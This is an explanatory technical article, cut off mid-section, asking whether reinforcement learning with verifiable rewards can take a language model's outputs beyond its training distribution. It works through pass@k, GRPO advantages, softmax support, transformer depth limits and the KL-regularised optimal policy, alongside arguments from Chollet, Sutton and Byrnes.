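# Can reinforcement learning with online updates take a model's outputs beyond its training distribution?

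## What "outside the training distribution" can mean, and how reinforcement learning updates a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it then answers questions, writes code or works through mathematics problems by repeatedly adding a short piece of text to what is already there. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a further stage of training in which the model produces outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

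Reinforcement learning with online updates produced the "reasoning models" that began with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and researchers disagree about what it adds. Some hold that it only brings out what the model could already produce, if only rarely. Others hold that repeated updates let a model produce outputs that it couldn't after its original training. The disagreement is partly about evidence and in good part about what "outside the training distribution" means. The phrase has at least five meanings, and an output can be outside the distribution under one and well inside it under another.

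### From an input to an output

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given an input $x$ and the tokens produced so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program draws a token at random with those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete output $y$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

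$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The weights $\theta$ are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. These probabilities don't change while the weights stay fixed, so even if two runs on the same input produce different texts, both are sampled from the same distribution.

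Users can change how tokens are sampled without changing the model's weights. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. A top-p setting of 0.95 keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95% and sets the probability of the rest to zero.

The running example is the puzzle of making 1,013 from 7, 11, 12 and 13, using each number once and any of the four arithmetic operations. One solution is 7 × 11 × 13 + 12.

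### How training changes the weights

In pretraining, developers run the network over the training text and adjust the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Formally, they minimise the average of $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over the data. Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to imitate supplied text, applying the same loss to a smaller set of example outputs written by people or other models.

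In RL, the model produces its own training text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the stages that follow pretraining, explains that fine-tuning pushes the model towards particular tokens, while RL works on whole responses and indicates which are better and which to avoid. The score only sets the direction in which the weights move, so some suspect that RL cannot add anything the model could not already produce.

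The base model is the model at the start of RL, and it is not always a purely pretrained one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL. Its base models for mathematics came straight from pretraining, but for code and images it followed the usual open-source practice of starting from instruction-tuned models. An output that is new relative to a pretrained model may be routine for an instruction-tuned one.

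### One step of RLVR

Most of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check gives each output a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The check might compare the output with a known answer or run unit tests, which are small programs that run the submitted code on known cases. For the puzzle, a few lines of code can confirm that an expression uses each number once and equals 1,013.

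The company DeepSeek-AI published concrete settings in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RLVR. Each training step took 32 questions and 16 rollouts (complete sampled outputs) per question, 512 in all. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares every rollout with the others for the same question and computes an advantage for it:

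$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If one of the sixteen rollouts solves the puzzle, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. (This arithmetic leaves out DeepSeek's second reward, for correct formatting.) The update raises the probability of each token in the correct rollout, in its own context, and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If four of the sixteen had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1.73 and −0.58, so a correct rollout is reinforced more strongly when success is rare. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets the same credit as the step that solved the puzzle. Only repetition over many rollouts separates the two. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400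 training steps.

If all sixteen rollouts fail or all sixteen succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. According to Lambert, many developers therefore filter their problems in advance and keep those that the starting model solves in 20% to 80% of attempts. This saves computing time, but it also removes most of the problems that could show whether an ordinary RLVR run reaches solutions the base model almost never finds. Partial credit, for instance for the share of unit tests passed, can provide a signal when no rollout in the group fully succeeds.

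Two mechanisms limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further in the favoured direction once it has changed by more than a set factor since the rollout. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, discourages the policy from departing from a reference model. This penalty was weak in DeepSeek's run. Its coefficient was 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the reference moved with the policy. Lambert reports that many other reasoning runs used no KL penalty.

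### Offline, online and continual updating

An update is online when it uses outputs sampled from the current or a very recent version of the model. Offline RL instead uses a fixed set of outputs collected before training starts.

Online and offline training differ by degree. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure the difference with $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the copy of the model that generates the rollouts. Fully online training has $s = 1$, and offline training has $s = \infty$. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics problems at several settings of $s$. Its accuracy on the MATH500 test started at 47.4% and rose to 53.7% with offline training. All the online and semi-online variants reached between 57% and 59%, including one that refreshed only every 100 updates.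 Fresher rollouts therefore helped, but refreshing after every update brought no clear further gain, at least for this one small model. Because these figures are average accuracies, they don't show whether the model solved any problem it could not solve before.

Real runs are rarely strictly online. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the weights had been updated 15 times before the last batch was used. Lambert adds that keeping the sampling and training weights exactly synchronised slows training substantially. Even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that computes updates can give slightly different probabilities for the same output.

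"Online" describes the training run, not use by customers. Once the run ends, developers normally freeze the weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) calls current models "largely static after their initial deployment". Anything such a model learns from a conversation stays in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and is lost when the session ends. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes the freezing to the cost and complexity of continual updates, and proposes an external library of skills that grows while the weights stay fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of changing the weights is that the operator loses certification, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact set of weights.

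Continual updating removes the boundary between training and use. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes the aim as learning new data or tasks step by step while keeping earlier knowledge. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) concludes that the kind of change in the world determines whether a model's weights must change or external scaffolding is enough. For the great majority of models in use, the model released after thousands of online updates again has a single fixed distribution, though a different one from the base model's.

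### Five senses of "outside"

In most of machine learning, "out of distribution" describes inputs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, has in mind cases such as a model trained on one language or subject area that loses accuracy on another. The dispute about RL is about outputs, and the point of comparison is the base model and the data behind it. The comparison has to stay anchored there. Once RL has trained on a rollout, that rollout is itself training data, and by a moving standard nothing the run had rewarded would ever count as outside. An output or result can be outside in these senses:

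1. The text is absent from the training data.
2. The base model gives the output a very low probability.
3. The base model gives the output a probability of zero, so that it lies outside the exact support.
4. The output solves a problem that the base model does not solve within a stated number of samples, so that it lies outside the effective support.
5. The result is new to the world.

Suppose that the line "7 × 11 × 13 + 12 = 1,013" occurs nowhere in the training data and that the base model solves the puzzle in one attempt out of a thousand. The solution is then new as text (sense 1) and unlikely (sense 2), but its probability is above zero, so it is not outside the training distribution in sense 3. Whether the puzzle counts as unsolved (sense 4) depends on the number of attempts, since the model will probably fail in ten but almost certainly succeed at least once in ten thousand. Perhaps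 nobody has ever written that line down, but anyone could work it out by hand, so no one would call it a discovery (sense 5).

A model may fail to solve a problem even when the solution is in its training data. One old puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. The answer, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), is well known among puzzle fans and is very probably in the training data of any large model, but a weak model may still fail to produce it in a thousand attempts.

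Each sense is hard to measure in its own way. Absence from the training data (sense 1) is hard to check because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the training mixture of a large model is usually opaque. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem in a toy setting. It uses a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain essentially no typing errors, and tests it on inputs with typing errors added deliberately. This tests unfamiliar inputs rather than new outputs, but a clean test of sense 1 would need the same control over the training data. Sense 1 is also a low standard, because almost any long paragraph counts as new if only exact copies are ruled out.

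Low probability can be a misleading sign that an output is outside the training distribution, because probability falls with length. An output of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about $10^{-46}$, so even the most ordinary long text is extremely improbable. One remedy is to look at individual tokens. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) compared models' own responses with responses from existing datasets and found that a small number of outlier tokens distinguished the dataset responses, while most tokens looked ordinary. For problem-solving, it is more useful to add up the probabilities of all correct outputs, which gives the chance $s$ that a single sample succeeds.

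When a model is sampled without restrictions, almost no output has zero probability, because the usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. A top-p setting below 1 can cut off unlikely tokens, so a claim about exact support has to include the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, while Lanchantin and colleagues sampled their training rollouts at 1.0 and 1.0, which cuts nothing off. Yue and colleagues also point out that, with an astronomically large number of samples, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. Having a correct solution in the exact support is therefore almost no achievement, and experiments with a fixed number of samples measure the effective support.

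Novelty to the world is a fact about the existing literature, and no probability computed from the model can settle it.

### Pass@k

The usual yardstick for effective support is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. If one sample succeeds with probability $s$, and the samples are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-s)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - s)^k$$

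For the puzzle, with $s = 0.001$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is 0.1% at $k = 1$, 1.6% at $k = 16$, 12% at $k = 128$ and 64% at $k = 1{,}024$.

The figure for $k = 16$ is also the chance that a group of sixteen rollouts contains a correct one for GRPO to reinforce. DeepSeek's run went through each question 1.6 times on average, so a problem at $s = 0.001$ had roughly a 2.5% chance of producing a correct rollout during the run, unless training on other problems raised $s$ in the meantime. Lambert describes another style of RLVR that revisits a small set of problems hundreds or thousands of times. After a hundred passes with sixteen rollouts each, the chance of at least one success is about 80%, even if $s$ stays at 0.001.

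A model that fails at large $k$ may still be able to solve the problem. If $s = 0.001$, there is a 36% chance that all 1,024 samples fail, so "the base model never solved it" holds only for the number of samples drawn. Successes can also mislead. When the check only compares a final number, a faulty argument can reach the right answer, and this becomes more likely with more samples. Yue and colleagues therefore read a selection of the mathematical solutions by hand. For code, they rely on unit tests, since passing all of them by luck is nearly impossible.

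Averaged over many problems, pass@k can also distinguish models that have the same score on a single attempt. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at $k = 1$, and so does a model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. At $k = 10$, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.9%.

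## The argument that a fixed model's outputs are bounded

The case for a bound on what a frozen model can produce usually runs along these lines:

1. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so the model gives each input one fixed distribution over outputs.
2. Training chose those weights by fitting them to a body of data.
3. A function fitted to data can only return or blend what the data contained.
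4. So a frozen model's outputs stay inside its training distribution, and only a change to the weights could take them outside.

Developers do fit these models to data and then fix their weights, but it is harder to determine whether fitting confines a model to its data. Even if it does, RL refits the weights to the model's own scored rollouts, which only produces another fitted function that developers will soon freeze. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore needs a further reason to think the new function would not be confined too.

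### Who argues for a bound, and why

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, comes closest to the argument as stated. In the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a deep learning model as a large curve fitted to a dataset and then frozen, so that it becomes a static database that supports only retrieval. On his account, a language model learns millions of small text-processing programs through this fitting. It can also blend neighbouring programs, for example to explain how to sort a list in the style of a pirate, but he holds that it cannot solve problems with no direct equivalent in the training data.

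Chollet's evidence is a set of failures on easy questions. For some months after ChatGPT's release, the model answered that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the usual trick question has one kilo of each. Developers have since trained many such failures away, but Chollet considers this patching. He includes RL in his criticism, writing that a deep network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whether by supervised or reinforcement learning, while people can work out the physics and succeed in a few attempts.

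Chollet has qualified the claim more than once. The forum post *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* quotes him as saying that language models can't adapt to novelty, "at least until you start doing active inference" or put them in a search loop. OpenAI's o3, which was trained with RL to reason at length, later scored 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test in an expensive configuration, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

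A year later, the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still described frontier reasoning as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". It previewed ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that require exploration and planning. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best frontier score on these puzzles was 0.50% at their release in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*) and 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard test software (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The blanket claim that these models fail on simple unfamiliar puzzles is therefore harder to defend now. The scores can't show whether the newer model went beyond its training distribution, because it also had new training data, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely that data resembled the test.

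Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL, has a different objection. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that language models mimic people and have no goal, so they have no standard by which one output is right and another wrong. He also said that they don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel asked why RL on mathematics problems doesn't supply the missing goal. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to computation and planning, whereas a learner has to discover the facts of the physical world by experience. This is a large concession here, because most RLVR experiments are on mathematics and code.

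Sutton and David Silver, another leading RL researcher, also argue from the data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They write that human data can't contain new theorems and technologies that lie beyond current human understanding. They imagine a model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago, which would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from the first explanation to the second by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that a system that never does so becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

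Silver and Sutton's main example of going beyond human data is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. This training used information that wasn't in the human data, namely which attempted proofs were valid. In a footnote to their essay, they say that the adaptation may happen through weight updates or within the context, so their argument doesn't depend on the weights changing.

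In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) asks the reader to imagine a transformer (the network design behind current language models) trained to predict another program's moves as that program learns an Atari game over a million steps. After training, the transformer's weights are frozen. To go on imitating the learner, it would have to use only its temporary activations to reproduce what happens as the other program repeatedly changes its weights. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. He thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or the same person after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the process of learning in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field.

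He lists "LLMs are dumb" among the conclusions readers should not draw, and he grants that a model can recombine familiar things in new ways. He denies that it can produce a new body of concepts, which is closer to sense 5 (new to the world) than to new text. Neither he nor Chollet nor Sutton bases his argument on outputs having zero probability.

### Positive probability excludes almost nothing

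In its strictest reading, the conclusion would mean that the frozen model gives outside outputs no probability at all (sense 3). The softmax, the formula that turns the network's scores $z_i$ into probabilities, rules this out:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A language model computes token probabilities by exponentiating finite scores, which always gives positive numbers, so unrestricted sampling can produce any finite string that the generation rules permit. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) start from this fact in *The Invisible Leash?* and add that training can raise a correct answer's probability from negligible to observable without changing the exact support, which is the set of strings with nonzero probability.

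Computers do produce zero probabilities, through rounding and truncation. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest is rounded to a probability of exactly zero. In the common 16-bit half-precision format, a gap of about 17 is enough. Truncation matters much more than it seems to. Yue and colleagues ran their tests with temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. If the model gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%, this temperature changes them to 97.5% and 2.5%. The first option alone now exceeds 95%, so top-p removes the second.

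If the only route to a solution ran through that 10% token, the model could find the solution under unrestricted sampling but never under these settings. An update that raised the token's probability from 10% to 20% would make the token available again, with a probability of 9% after the temperature adjustment. This modest change would formally take the model beyond its exact support. Most problems have many routes to a solution, though, so truncation will rarely remove all of them.

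At the other extreme, a model can easily find a solution even when every string that expresses it is extremely improbable. Suppose that a 500-token solution, with a probability of 0.9 for each token, has a total probability of about $10^{-23}$, and that 66 places in it allow two equally likely wordings. The $2^{66}$, or about $7 \times 10^{19}$, versions of the solution then have a combined probability of about 0.001. The model would find the solution about once in a thousand attempts, but it would be very unlikely to repeat any particular version.

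Wu and colleagues therefore call a question accessible if its correct completions have a total probability above a chosen threshold $\epsilon$ under the actual sampling settings. This is a version of sense 4, and it makes the idea of a bound more informative, because a frozen model has a fixed success rate on each question and for many questions that rate is too low to be useful. The rate has to be measured, since it can't be derived from the fact that the weights are fixed.

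### Does fitting to data keep a model inside the data?

A toy model can fit its training data as well as possible and still produce new text (sense 1). Suppose the only training sentence is "the cat chased the dog" and the model looks only at the previous word. In the data, "the" is followed by "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, and every other word has one successor. The best fit to these counts produces "the dog" with probability 1/2 and the original sentence with probability 1/4. The remaining 1/4 goes to sentences such as "the cat chased the cat chased the dog", which contain the phrase "chased the cat" that never occurs in the data. The new sentences arise because the model stores rules about which word follows which, and these rules can combine in ways not seen in the data. They are not caused by a softmax spreading probability across all words, since this model has none.

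Chollet would call this interpolation, and the word has caused a dispute of its own. In 2021 Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun took the geometric definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*: a new point is an interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. With one measurement, such as height, nearly every new person falls between the shortest and the tallest already measured. With many measurements this stops being true. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, a known theorem says that the number of training points has to grow faster than about

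$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

for a new point to be likely to fall inside the hull. At $d = 100$, this is about $10^{13}$ points. Tests on standard image collections gave the same picture, and moving from pixels to the networks' internal representations didn't rescue interpolation. By this definition, models that do well on new images are extrapolating nearly all the time.

This refutes the claim that networks only interpolate in the geometric sense, but the result is weaker than it sounds, because if almost every new input counts as extrapolation, the label no longer separates a routine holiday photograph from a strange image. Chollet also uses "interpolation" differently, to mean movement along a curved surface that the network has learned. Two points on that surface can have a sensible intermediate even when the straight line between them leaves it. The theorem doesn't apply to this definition,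 but unless someone can say in advance which outputs lie on the learned surface, any success can be counted as interpolation afterwards.

Text allows a more direct measurement, because researchers can search the training data for exact sequences of $n$ words or tokens, known as n-grams. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues did this for four models, the largest of them GPT-2, in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2021). They compared the models' text with human text from each model's test set. The models' text was clearly less novel than the human text in local structure, such as which pairs of words depend on each other, but as novel or more so in overall sentence structure. The models also sometimes copied long passages, some of them over 1,000 words.

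In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), Merrill, Smith and Elazar also measured the share of generated n-grams that never occur in the training data. They studied the Pythia models, whose training data are public, using an index that finds matches of any length. For sequences longer than four tokens, the models' text was less novel than human writing, and for shorter ones it was more novel. Larger models copied more, as did models sampled with more restrictive settings. The difference from human writing is one of degree, since the models routinely produce unseen sequences without any RL.

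Post-training seems to lower this kind of novelty. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2025), Lu, Sclar and colleagues gave texts higher scores the less of them could be reassembled from snippets found on the web. Professional authors scored 66.2% higher on average than language models, and alignment training cut the models' scores by 30.1% on average. This was training towards human preferences rather than RLVR, so the figure may not apply to RLVR, but it is evidence against assuming that updates from scored outputs make text less like existing text.

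Unusual wording also isn't worth much by itself. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues collected 7,542 judgements from 26 expert writers. About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty did not strike the experts as creative. For the open models in the study, more novel wording also tended to fit its context less well.

### When a model outplays the people it copies

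A stronger form of the argument holds that a model trained to imitate can be no better than the best of those it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained transformers on human games from the website Lichess, keeping only games by players below a rating ceiling, and rated the models by playing them against a chess engine. The models with ceilings of 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of around 1,500 when sampled at a temperature close to zero. A model with a ceiling of 1,500 didn't exceed it in the same way, which the researchers attributed to less variety among its training games.

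Lowering the sampling temperature works like taking a vote among the players. Suppose that in some position 40% of players choose the best move and the others split among three mistakes, 20% each. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 reproduces this mixture, so it plays the best move 40% of the time and earns the players' average result. At temperature 0.5 it plays the best move 57% of the time, and near temperature zero it almost always does. Individual players blunder at different moments, so a model that always plays the most common move avoids most of their blunders.

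The games are outside the training distribution in sense 2, since no one below the ceiling played that well so consistently. But every move is ordinary, and the model reached this level without a reward or an update. So performing better than every source in the training data doesn't prove that RL, or anything else, has added new moves, though that is a common inference.

The vote also fails when most players make the same mistake. If 60% make it, a low temperature makes the model repeat it every time. A reward can favour the 40% who got it right, because it depends on the result of the game rather than on how popular a move is. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues later described further ways for a model to outperform its sources. Besides averaging away scattered errors, a model can draw on whichever source is expert in the question, or generalise by combining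 knowledge that no single source had in full.

### The same function with new inputs

The function in the first premise maps each input to a fixed result, but the inputs can vary, so a fixed model can still produce new outputs. A pocket calculator's circuits do not change, yet it can display sums that no one has worked out before. Similarly, a language model asked to repeat forty random digits will usually print a string that is not in any training set.

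Tools can make a fixed model much more likely to produce a correct answer. The 1,013 puzzle allows 24 orders of the numbers, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place brackets, or 7,680 expressions in all. A model that can write and run a short program to try them all can solve the puzzle nearly every time, even if it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts when it answers directly. Its weights are the same in both cases, but running the program provides the information about which expression works. A comparison of effective support (sense 4) therefore has to state which tools the model had, as well as the number of samples.

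Stored notes work in a similar way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a chatbot's memory of its user sits in a separate database, which the model can consult while its weights stay frozen. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that such memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, because the model usually just lacks the right information, but concedes that real gains in intelligence come only with the next generation of models.

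In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton denies that such systems learn: "Their weights never change." Javed, who founded a company with him, more precisely grants that new context changes the model's state and therefore its predictions, but complains that the learning stops there. He also says that current systems lack the skill of forming new abstractions and planning with them. The argument depends on whether new inputs can do everything that new weights can, which depends partly on what a frozen network can compute.

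### Limits that come from the architecture

A frozen model does have some bounds that have little to do with its training data. Its vocabulary and maximum output length are finite, so the number of possible outputs is also finite. This bound hardly matters, because it excludes only outputs that are too long to fit. Llama 3.1, the model family that Lanchantin and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which gives about $10^{5108}$ different strings of 1,000 tokens.

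The softmax bottleneck limits which next-token probabilities a model can produce. A network computes the scores for all tokens from one internal list of numbers, which is much shorter than the vocabulary (4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1). Yang, Dai and colleagues showed in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (first released in 2017) that such a model can't represent every pattern of next-token probabilities exactly, however long it trains. In the smallest case, the list has a single number $h$ and three tokens get the scores $-h$, $0$ and $h$. Whatever $h$ is, the middle token is never more likely than both of the others, and its probability never exceeds 1/3. Training can change which token is in the middle, but when the list has only one number, some token always is.

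The effect appears to be small in real models. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022), Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez looked for tokens that can never receive the highest probability. They found some in 13 of 150 models, and those tokens were very infrequent.

Depth is the limit that bears most on reasoning. A transformer computes each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform in that pass. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal made this precise for transformers whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input length. One pass of such a model can compute only what a class of shallow circuits called $\mathsf{TC}^0$ can compute. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the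 input length.

An example is the problem of working out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of swaps. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that circuits of this kind can't solve it for lists of every length. A model that must answer at once should therefore fail when the list is long enough, whatever its weights, so RL can't prevent the failure.

Each step is easy if the model is allowed to write down the order of the cups after every swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that this intermediate writing adds little if the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with the input length. If the number grows linearly, the model can track the cups, and if it grows polynomially, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Silver and Sutton make the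 same point informally when they say that a language model can act as a universal computer by adding tokens to its own context.

These theorems establish what a model could do with some setting of its weights, but not that training finds that setting. They do show how RL can matter without changing the architecture. Updates can't add a layer, but they can make a model more likely to write out the intermediate steps that compensate for having too few layers.

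### The linear algebra experiment

Byrnes accepts that a model with a scratchpad could in principle emulate any computer, but considers this irrelevant in practice. His test case is a model trained on text with all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed. The experimenter then puts linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window and asks hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail. To follow a sentence about eigenvectors, it needs to understand matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and all of this has to happen within one pass through the layers. He argues that writing notes doesn't help, because the next pass processes them with the same unchanged weights, so the model can't understand the notes any better than the textbooks. A student with the same books would need weeks to learn the material, and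 her brain would be changing throughout.

A commenter on the post disputed the step about notes. When a model writes down an insight, the output of the late layers in one pass becomes input to the early layers in the next. The model also keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens (the KV cache), which in the commenter's view can serve the same purpose as updated weights. RL could then train the model to write the explanations that its early layers can use best. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in a single pass. The commenter thought that a suitable text might well exist for some near-future model, but agreed that today's models would fail the test.

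Nobody has run the experiment, as Byrnes says. The theorems on written-out reasoning support the commenter's view of what is possible, since they show that notes can remove the limit on sequential steps. But they assume weights that already suit the task, and Byrnes doubts that a model could have such weights for concepts it has never encountered. His evidence is indirect. He points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and he cites reports that models fall back on familiar concepts when the work is sufficiently innovative.

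Even if Byrnes is right, his argument would limit only a frozen model's ability to learn whole fields from context. The model could still produce text it has never seen, solve problems absent from its data using concepts it already has, and beat its teachers at chess. Byrnes expects "real" continual learning to come from an algorithm that changes the weights step by step as it runs. RL with online updates also does this, but what a model can learn that way depends on how each update changes the probabilities of its outputs.

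## What the mathematics says an update can reach

For each problem $x$, RLVR tries to raise the chance $s$ that a sampled output passes the automatic check. With a reward $R$ of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure,

$$s(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

The sum runs over every possible output, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. This turns the gradient of $s$, the direction in which small weight changes raise it fastest, into an average over the model's own outputs:

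$$\nabla_\theta s = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

A training run estimates this average from $n$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x,y_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, and GRPO is a refinement of it. An output the model did not sample has no term in the sum, so it contributes nothing directly to the update, however good it is.

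GRPO also gives wrong rollouts a negative weight, so an undiscovered solution can gain a little probability when the model becomes less likely to repeat a failure. This gain carries no information about which output is right. In the simplest case, where every output has its own independently adjustable score, the probability taken from failed outputs spreads over all the others in proportion to their existing probabilities, and nearly all of it goes to other wrong outputs.

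The simple case also shows how weak the signal is for rare solutions. If $z_y$ is the score of output $y$, then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(R(y) - s\big)$$

When the only correct output has a probability of $10^{-5}$, the average gradient with respect to its score is about $10^{-5}$, a hundred times smaller than it would be at a probability of $10^{-3}$.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

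Wu and colleagues work out what an update would do if sampling were no obstacle. Let $q$ be the base model and $c$ its chance of producing a correct output, and look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for leaving the base model. The best policy is the base model reweighted by $e^{\beta R}$, with a constant $Z = 1 - c + e^{\beta} c$ that makes the probabilities add up to one:

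$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{\beta}}{Z}\,q(y \mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{Z}\,q(y \mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

This follows because the objective equals $\big(\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)\big)/\beta$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so no other policy does as well as $\pi_\beta$.

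The formula multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, $e^\beta/Z$, which is at least 1, and divides that of every wrong output by $Z$. If one correct solution was nine times as likely as another before the update, it still is afterwards. An output with probability zero stays at zero, so the exact support (sense 3) does not grow. Because $s$ can only rise, pass@k cannot fall for any $k$. The update only amplifies correct outputs the model could already produce, but it can still bring a problem into the effective support (sense 4) if the base model's chance of solving it was above zero but too small to notice. "Correct" here means only that the check accepts the output, so the update amplifies a faulty argument with the right final number just as much as a sound one.

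Comparisons before and after RL training show that models sometimes fail to solve problems their base models could solve. The ideal update never lowers the chance of success on any problem, so these losses must come from the ways real training departs from it.

One departure arises in the optimisation, because a correct output's score rises in proportion to its current probability, by the derivative above. If two correct solutions have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01, a step with learning rate 1 raises their scores by 0.089 and 0.0089, and the ratio of their probabilities grows from 10 to 10.8. Over many steps, this favours the common solution at the expense of the rare one. Finite sampling adds to the effect, because the rare solution seldom appears among the rollouts. If each problem had its own scores, GRPO would still raise the overall success rate on the problem, and only the variety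 of solutions would shrink. When problems share weights, an update for one problem changes the outputs for others, so a model can lose the ability to solve a problem at all.

### A fixed reference and a moving one

Suppose that correct outputs have a total probability of 0.001 and that $e^\beta = 9$. The ideal update multiplies the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by $e^\beta$. If the reference model stays fixed, the best policy succeeds with probability $0.009/1.008$, or about 0.009, however long training continues. If the developers replace the reference with the latest policy after each round, the odds grow ninefold every round.

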